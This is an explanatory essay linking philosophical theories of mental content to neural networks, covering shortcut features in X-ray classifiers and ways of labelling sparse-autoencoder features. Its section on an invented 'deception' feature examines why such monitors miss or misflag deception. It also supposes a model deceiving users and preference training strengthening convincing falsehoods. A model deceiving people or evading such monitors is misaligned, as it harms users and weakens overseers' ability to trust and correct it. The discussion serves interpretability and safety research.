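A collapsed lung is part of the cause of the drain. On Neander's theory, a unit that responds to drains may therefore represent pneumothorax, although relying on drains is a standard example of a shortcut. Engineers object to this shortcut because a drain appears only after treatment has begun. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that relies on drains could miss the condition in emergency patients, who have not yet had treatment. So a causal theory of content separates the hospital marker from the lung shadows, but it does not separate every shortcut from the features engineers want a network to use.

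### What further learning would correct

Buckner proposes determining a state's content by how it would probably change in the future, rather than by its past. On his theory, the content is the property that error correction would probably lead the state to track better in its present environment, if it changed the state at all. When his daughter was three, she called a tiger at the zoo a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities do not show that she had made a mistake. But her experience would predictably lead her to tell them apart, so he argues that her concept was already about cats.

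This kind of learning does not need a teacher who already knows the content. Someone who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack and notices that it does not. The failed prediction changes the person's concept, and over many such failures the concept settles on whatever group of features reliably occurs together. Buckner thinks this is usually a natural kind in simple animals' environments.

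On Buckner's theory, frogs that never stop snapping at pellets have no forward-looking content, although he allows that they may have a more basic kind that comes from natural selection. Ewert's toads might come a little closer to having it, since they can learn to ignore a dummy. A classifier whose weights stay fixed once a hospital starts to use it is like the frog, so its units have no forward-looking content, however many patients it misclassifies.

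Suppose, however, that the engineers continue training at the new hospital, with correct labels. The arithmetic suggests that this won't turn the marker unit into a pneumonia detector. Each of the 250 marked images with pneumonia now pushes $w$ up by 0.1, and each of the 250 marked images without pneumonia pushes it down by 0.9. As $w$ falls towards zero, the network stops using the unit. Corrections to the unit's incoming weights are proportional to $w$, so they shrink too. Unless the unit becomes somewhat sensitive to the lungs before this happens, it will go on detecting the marker and the network will ignore it.

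A study of chest drains suggests that much of the correction can take place after the unit. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on X-rays in which 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images where the drain pointed to the right answer, and 0.23 where it pointed to the wrong one. They then left the network unchanged but adjusted its final scores separately for patients with and without drains, and the AUC became 0.73 on both sets. If the scores had contained information only about drains, this adjustment would have brought both figures to about 0.5. So the network had also learned something about the lungs, and its last layers had given the drain too much influence.

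The result does not show that ordinary training would leave the earlier units unchanged, because the adjustment could not have changed them. The adjustment also requires someone to label whether each patient has a drain. But the result makes "marker" at least as likely as "pneumonia" to be the forward-looking content of a unit like the invented one. Engineers could test this by continuing to train many copies of the network and seeing what the unit comes to respond to, whereas questions about the evolution of toads have no such practical test.

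Buckner would not apply the theory this way. He attributes contents to whole animals, not to their parts, and he sets aside networks that learn from labels because they "require a programmer or oracle to perform the very semantic work that needs explaining". For example, if the new hospital's labels recorded every suspected case of pneumonia, training would correct the classifier towards identifying suspected cases, so whoever wrote the labels would have determined what it was learning to represent.

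His theory suits networks that learn by predicting their own input, for example by filling in missing parts of an image. The marker is useful to such a network because it predicts the lettering, grain and range of greys that one hospital's equipment produces in the rest of the image. Zech and colleagues found that the hospital accounted for more of the variation among their images than pneumonia did. If the network had a unit that fired at the marker, correcting its prediction errors would probably make the unit track the hospital, and the unit's forward-looking content would then be the hospital rather than the marker or pneumonia.

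## Labelling language-model features by input, effect or benefit

The hospital-marker unit was easy to describe because the example came with a full list of what made it fire. Nobody has such a list for a language model, a network that predicts how a text continues, so after training, researchers have to work out what a great many units respond to. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the training text, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

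Single units are hard to label because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a layer represents more things than it has units, by using a separate direction for each. A direction is a particular pattern of activity across many units. To find these directions, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the finished language model. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

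$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + z_1\mathbf{d}_1 + z_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + z_m\mathbf{d}_m,$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, each $\mathbf{d}_j$ is a direction, and $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$. The autoencoder has its own loss, which penalises inaccurate approximations and, in the standard version, the total amount of activation. As a result, almost all the features have an activation of zero for any one token.

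Researchers use "feature" both for the direction and for whatever it represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend distinguishing the two, as philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. Here, "feature" always means the direction. Williams and colleagues also ask whether a feature's content depends on its relation to the model's inputs or to its outputs. Researchers have tried labelling features in both ways.

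### Labels from what activates a feature

The older method began with image networks. According to Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, researchers searched a collection of images for those that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for what the images had in common. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues automated a similar procedure for language models, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. It has four steps:

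1. Run a large amount of text through the model and record the neuron's activation at each token.
2. Collect the passages that activate it most.
3. Ask another language model to describe what these passages have in common.
4. Ask a language model to predict the neuron's activations on some passages from the description alone, and score the description by how well the predictions correlate with the real activations.

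Ewert did something similar with cardboard strips, except that he could design his stimuli to differ in one respect at a time. A high score means the label predicts when the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues point out that such evidence does not confirm that the feature plays any particular causal role in the model.

### Labels from what a feature does

The other method is to turn a feature up and see how the model's output changes. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is most active in sentences about competition in business and finance. Turning it up makes the model more likely to write about war. Neither description is complete by itself, because the feature promotes the idea of war in settings such as trade wars and bidding wars.

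They tried two ways of finding a feature's effect. The first, which takes less compute, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last layer's activity into a score for every token, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This ignores the effect of any layers between the feature and that matrix. The second holds the feature at a high activation while the model reads 32 short passages, then lists the tokens whose scores change most. Another language model turns each list into a description.

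Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested labels of both kinds on about 12,000 features from four language models. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average than the second five. In the output test, the researchers generate three sets of texts, amplifying the labelled feature for one set and a different feature for each of the other two. The label passes if a language model can use it to pick out the labelled feature's set, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

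Labels from activating passages usually did better on the input test, and labels from effects usually did better on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined the two sources generally did best on both tests.

The team also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23 they described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, as with the trade wars, and for another 23 the effect label was a more general version of the other. For the remaining 13 they had no clear relation. The sample included only labels that had passed the tests, so these figures don't measure how often the two kinds of label differ among features in general.

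Labels based on activating passages also depend on which passages researchers use. In some autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 model, up to 29% of the features looked dead because nothing in the text used had activated them. Similarly, an experimenter who had only moved strips sideways past a toad might have thought that its T5-2 cells were unresponsive. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used effect labels to guess what might activate the apparently dead features. Their new prompts activated 62% of those they tried in one part of the network and 9% in another.

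### When the trigger and the effect are different words

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how closely features' triggers match their effects. They used the matrix method to list the 20 tokens that each feature's direction should promote most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list, so 16 out of 20 would give a score of 0.8.

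The output score measures whether turning the feature up really does promote a token on the list. For the token on the list that the model ranks highest, let

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p,$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its rank among all the tokens the model knows, and $V$ is the number of those tokens. The output score is $P$ with the feature turned up minus $P$ without.

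| | Feature in layer 8 | Feature in layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the list | Forms of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Text with the feature turned far up | Repeats "school" | Repeats "hair" |

At a moderate setting, the "hair" feature produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. The "primary" feature had no useful effect at any setting.

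Arad and colleagues randomly sampled 6,800 features from two sizes of Gemma 2 and found that few scored high on both measures. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores, those in late layers had high output scores, and those in the middle often scored low on both. One of the exceptions was a feature for "contact", which filled the model's text with the word "lenses".

Because the two scores use the same list, a feature can do well on both only if it responds to the same words that it promotes. We should expect those words to differ, since the next word in a text is seldom a repeat of the last one. The scores therefore don't show that most features have either a trigger or an effect but not both. Something in the text other than the word "hair" must activate the "hair" feature. The "primary" feature also has an intelligible effect, since it makes the model continue as if it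 had just read "primary".

The finding is useful for steering, or turning features up to push a model's output towards some subject. By discarding features with low output scores, Arad and colleagues raised the average score on a standard steering test from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. They claim a two- to threefold improvement, but this compares their results with the lower scores that the test's makers had reported, so the selection of features accounts for only part of it. Asking the model in the prompt to mention the subject scored about 1.07.

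A later paper, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), also reports that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not, by themselves, the best choice for producing it.

### Why an effect lowered the loss

A feature's label could also describe what made the feature useful in training. Suppose the word "primary" occurs 100 times in the training text and is followed by "school" 60 of those times. Whenever the model reads "primary", a feature raises the probability of "school" from 0.1 to 0.5 and reduces the probabilities of all other words in proportion.

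| Next word | Occurrences | Change in loss each time | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "School" | 60 | −1.61 | −96.6 |
| Any other word | 40 | +0.59 | +23.5 |
| All | 100 | | −73.1 |

The feature's trigger is the word "primary", and its effect is to make "school" more probable. The benefit comes when "school" is the next word, so a benefit label would be something like "'school' comes next".

The effect occurs all 100 times, including the 40 times when it increases the loss, so an effect label can't replace a benefit label. In the toad, the corresponding effect of T5-2 firing is the snap, which also happens when the prey is made of cardboard. Millikan looks for what made an effect worthwhile, so on her approach 40 of the feature's 100 activations would be mistakes, although the effect label describes all 100 accurately.

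Effect labels can be an even worse guide to the benefit when researchers find them by turning a feature far up. To calculate the output score, Arad and colleagues added ten times the activation of the most active feature. If the model never reached such a level in training, its behavior at that level never raised or lowered the loss. A similar doubt applies to Ewert's electrode experiments, since a current can make a toad turn in ways that its normal brain activity would not.

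Baker and colleagues make a related distinction between useful information and information that a system uses. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls is normally useless, but it could affect what the rat does. The rat's brain could also contain useful information that doesn't affect its behaviour.

To find a benefit label for a feature, researchers could switch the feature off, run the model on its training text, and see where the loss rises. This would show what the feature contributes to the finished model. It might have contributed something else when training first strengthened it, so a claim about its history would need the same comparison on copies of the model saved during training.

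Anyone who labels a sparse autoencoder's feature by its benefit also assumes that the feature matches something the language model uses. This can be false, because the prediction loss shaped the language model, but researchers chose the autoencoder's features afterwards to approximate the model's activity. A feature can help with that approximation without matching anything the model uses. Neuroscientists don't face quite the same problem with T5-2 cells, which existed before anyone recorded from them.

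### How far Neander's argument applies

Neander's causal argument supports the trigger label over the benefit label. The model computes the activation of the "primary" feature before it receives the next word, so the next word cannot cause the activation. If we replaced "school" with "election" in the training text, the feature would be just as active at "primary". This case is clearer than the toad's, because the food is in front of the toad when its cells fire.

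The argument does not cover benefits that are common causes of the input word and the word that follows it. If an article is about education, its subject may be why the writer used both "primary" and "school". The feature would then respond to the subject by responding to "primary", much as Schulte's toads respond to potassium by responding to red, and Neander's extra clause might favour the subject as the feature's content.

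Her argument gives no reason to prefer the trigger label or the effect label over the other. "Food" and "worm-like" are rival descriptions of what is in front of the toad, but "makes 'school' more probable" describes the feature's effect on the output, not its input. A feature could have both descriptive and instructional content, as Neander allowed for T5-2 firing.

Her definition, which covers only sensory and perceptual states, suits a feature in an early layer that responds to a particular word. But the "hair" feature, four layers from the end of the model, may be more like a command to the muscles. Her explanatory argument doesn't decide the matter either, because we have to mention a feature's trigger to explain how it became active and its effect to explain what the model wrote next.

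### A feature labelled "deception"

The choice of label matters most when people rely on features to monitor a model's behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list monitoring as a possible safety use of this research, and warn that deceptive behaviour may go undetected while we understand so little about how models work. Williams and colleagues describe detecting deception as an open problem, partly because it is unclear what would count as a model deceiving someone.

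In this invented example, the automatic method labels a feature "deception", and researchers check the label on 1,000 conversations in which they know whether the model deceived the user.

| | Conversations | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| About deception, model honest | 100 | 90 |
| About deception, model deceives | 10 | 9 |
| About something else, model deceives | 10 | 1 |
| About something else, model honest | 880 | 0 |

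The feature is active in 90% of the conversations about deception and in almost none of the others, so the label would score very well. But if an alarm went off whenever the feature was active, the model would have deceived the user in only 10 of the 100 conversations that set it off. The alarm would also miss half of the deception, including nearly all the deception in conversations about other subjects.

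Whether the 90 remaining alarms are errors depends on what the feature represents. If it represents that the text is about deception, it is right when a user asks for help with a detective story. If it represents that the model is deceiving someone, it is wrong. A monitor could report different things depending on how researchers had arrived at the label:

| Kind of label | What the researchers found | What the monitor could report |
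|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The feature is active when the text mentions lies, fraud or disguises | The conversation is about deception |
| Effect | Turning it up produces more words such as "lie" and "betray" | The model is more likely to write about deception |
| Benefit | Switching it off makes the model worse at predicting stories about tricksters | The next part of the text probably involves a trick |

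None of these reports amounts to an accusation against the model. The effect label would come closer if turning the feature up made the model give false answers to plain questions. Even then, the model might have ways of deceiving people without this feature. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about refusal. If changing some activations changes how often a model refuses requests, those activations influence refusal in the cases tested, but they may not be the only mechanism, and changing them may not work on new kinds of request.

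A feature's benefit label could change if developers trained the model further, rewarding answers that human raters preferred. Suppose the raters sometimes preferred a convincing falsehood to an honest admission of ignorance, and the feature helped to produce such falsehoods. Training might then strengthen the feature because those falsehoods were rewarded, regardless of how it had first helped to predict stories. A benefit label based only on the original training text would leave out this later benefit.

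Neander's extra clause suggests a more hopeful reading. Some training text is deceptive, such as a swindler's letter, and the writer's intention to deceive helps cause its wording. A feature that responded to such wording might therefore represent that the writer is being deceptive. When the model is the writer, that content would be about the model's own conduct. But the feature in the example is a poor candidate for this reading, because it responds to the topic of a conversation whether or not anyone is being deceptive.

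To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need the equivalent of Ewert's worm and antiworm. They could have the model discuss fraud honestly in some conversations and mislead somebody about train times in others. They need the same care when training a probe, a small classifier that detects a chosen property from a model's activity. If all the examples of deception came from telling the model to lie, the probe might learn to detect the instruction instead, much as an X-ray classifier can learn to detect a chest drain.

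Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a one-word label doesn't specify what a model represents about a concept. The concepts of killing and of humans could both be active whether the model was representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, a feature for the concept of deception could be active when a model represents that it should deceive the user, that it should not, or that the user is deceiving it. The label also omits the model's attitude, since a model can represent deception as a goal or merely as something that has happened.

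"Deception" by itself is therefore not a content in the sense used for the toad, because it doesn't specify what would have to be true for the activation to be correct. The contents philosophers propose for the toad have the form "there is something worm-like there now". Chalmers proposes that researchers aim to log a system's beliefs, goals and similar states over time, which he expects to be a long-term project.

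### Information, use and possible error

In 2023 Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity in a language model represents some property. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports them, the activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property.

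Carrying information about something is a weak requirement for representing it. In the invented example, the model deceives the user in 2% of all conversations but in 10% of those in which the feature is active. The feature therefore carries information about the model's deception as well as about the subject of the conversation. Davies and Khakzar describe a similar difficulty with probes. A powerful enough probe can learn to make a distinction itself, so its success does not show that the model represents that distinction, though researchers have sometimes assumed it does.

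Testing the condition of use requires an intervention. Researchers could remove the information from the model's activity and see whether the model gets worse at the task. The condition requires more evidence than the usual trigger label does. It also requires more than evidence of an effect, because turning a feature up can change the output even if the model doesn't normally rely on that feature.

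Harding requires that a representation could be in error, because representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation should explain why it fails. *Representation in large language models* rejects this requirement on the grounds that neither explains anything by itself. Most philosophers in the debate about the toad would side with Harding.

We can also use the condition to test the label. If the feature represented that the model was deceiving the user, it would misrepresent the situation in 90 honest conversations. We could then check whether this error affected the later layers, for instance by making them add details that would support a lie. If they processed these conversations like any other discussion of fraud, that would count against the label.

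### Features in an untrained transformer

The strongest reason not to rely on trigger labels alone comes from networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models. These are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. One version was the ordinary trained model. Others had random weights, because the team either replaced the trained weights with random numbers or used the model from before training.

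For each autoencoder, the team sampled 100 features and had a language model write a label for each. To test the labels, they showed a language model passages with some tokens marked and asked it to judge from the label whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, which has 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in the smallest models. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random code every time it appeared.

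The control suggests why a random network can have features that are easy to label. Except in the control, a network gives the word "school" the same code each time, and random weights turn that code into a fairly consistent pattern of activity. An autoencoder can find this pattern, and the label "the word 'school'" will predict when it occurs. The features of the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, whereas the features of later layers in the trained models responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something of interest in a trained model.

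In the fully random versions, training had not favoured any of the language model's responses. (One version kept the trained codes for tokens, and the autoencoders themselves were always trained.) A feature that is active at "school" in such a network has a trigger but no response function, so on Neander's theory it represents nothing. Millikan would agree, because no later part of the network has the function of using the feature, and so a benefit label would have nothing to describe. Turning the feature up would presumably still change the output in some arbitrary way, so having an effect would not give it a content either.

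Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the trained language model and restricted parts of the autoencoder, such as its directions, to random values. The labels of these autoencoders scored 0.87 for predicting activations, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether changing features can make precise edits to the model's output, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. So tests of a feature's effects can fail to distinguish trained autoencoders from partly random ones, just as tests of its triggers can.

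Some of the restricted autoencoders were less random than this suggests. In one type, each direction could move away from its random starting point as long as its cosine similarity with that point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction at that limit has a component of 0.6 at right angles to its starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions to check which ones an autoencoder found. In the more realistic of two versions, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mainly found the directions that were active most often. If deception by a model is rare, they would be likely to miss a direction that tracks it.
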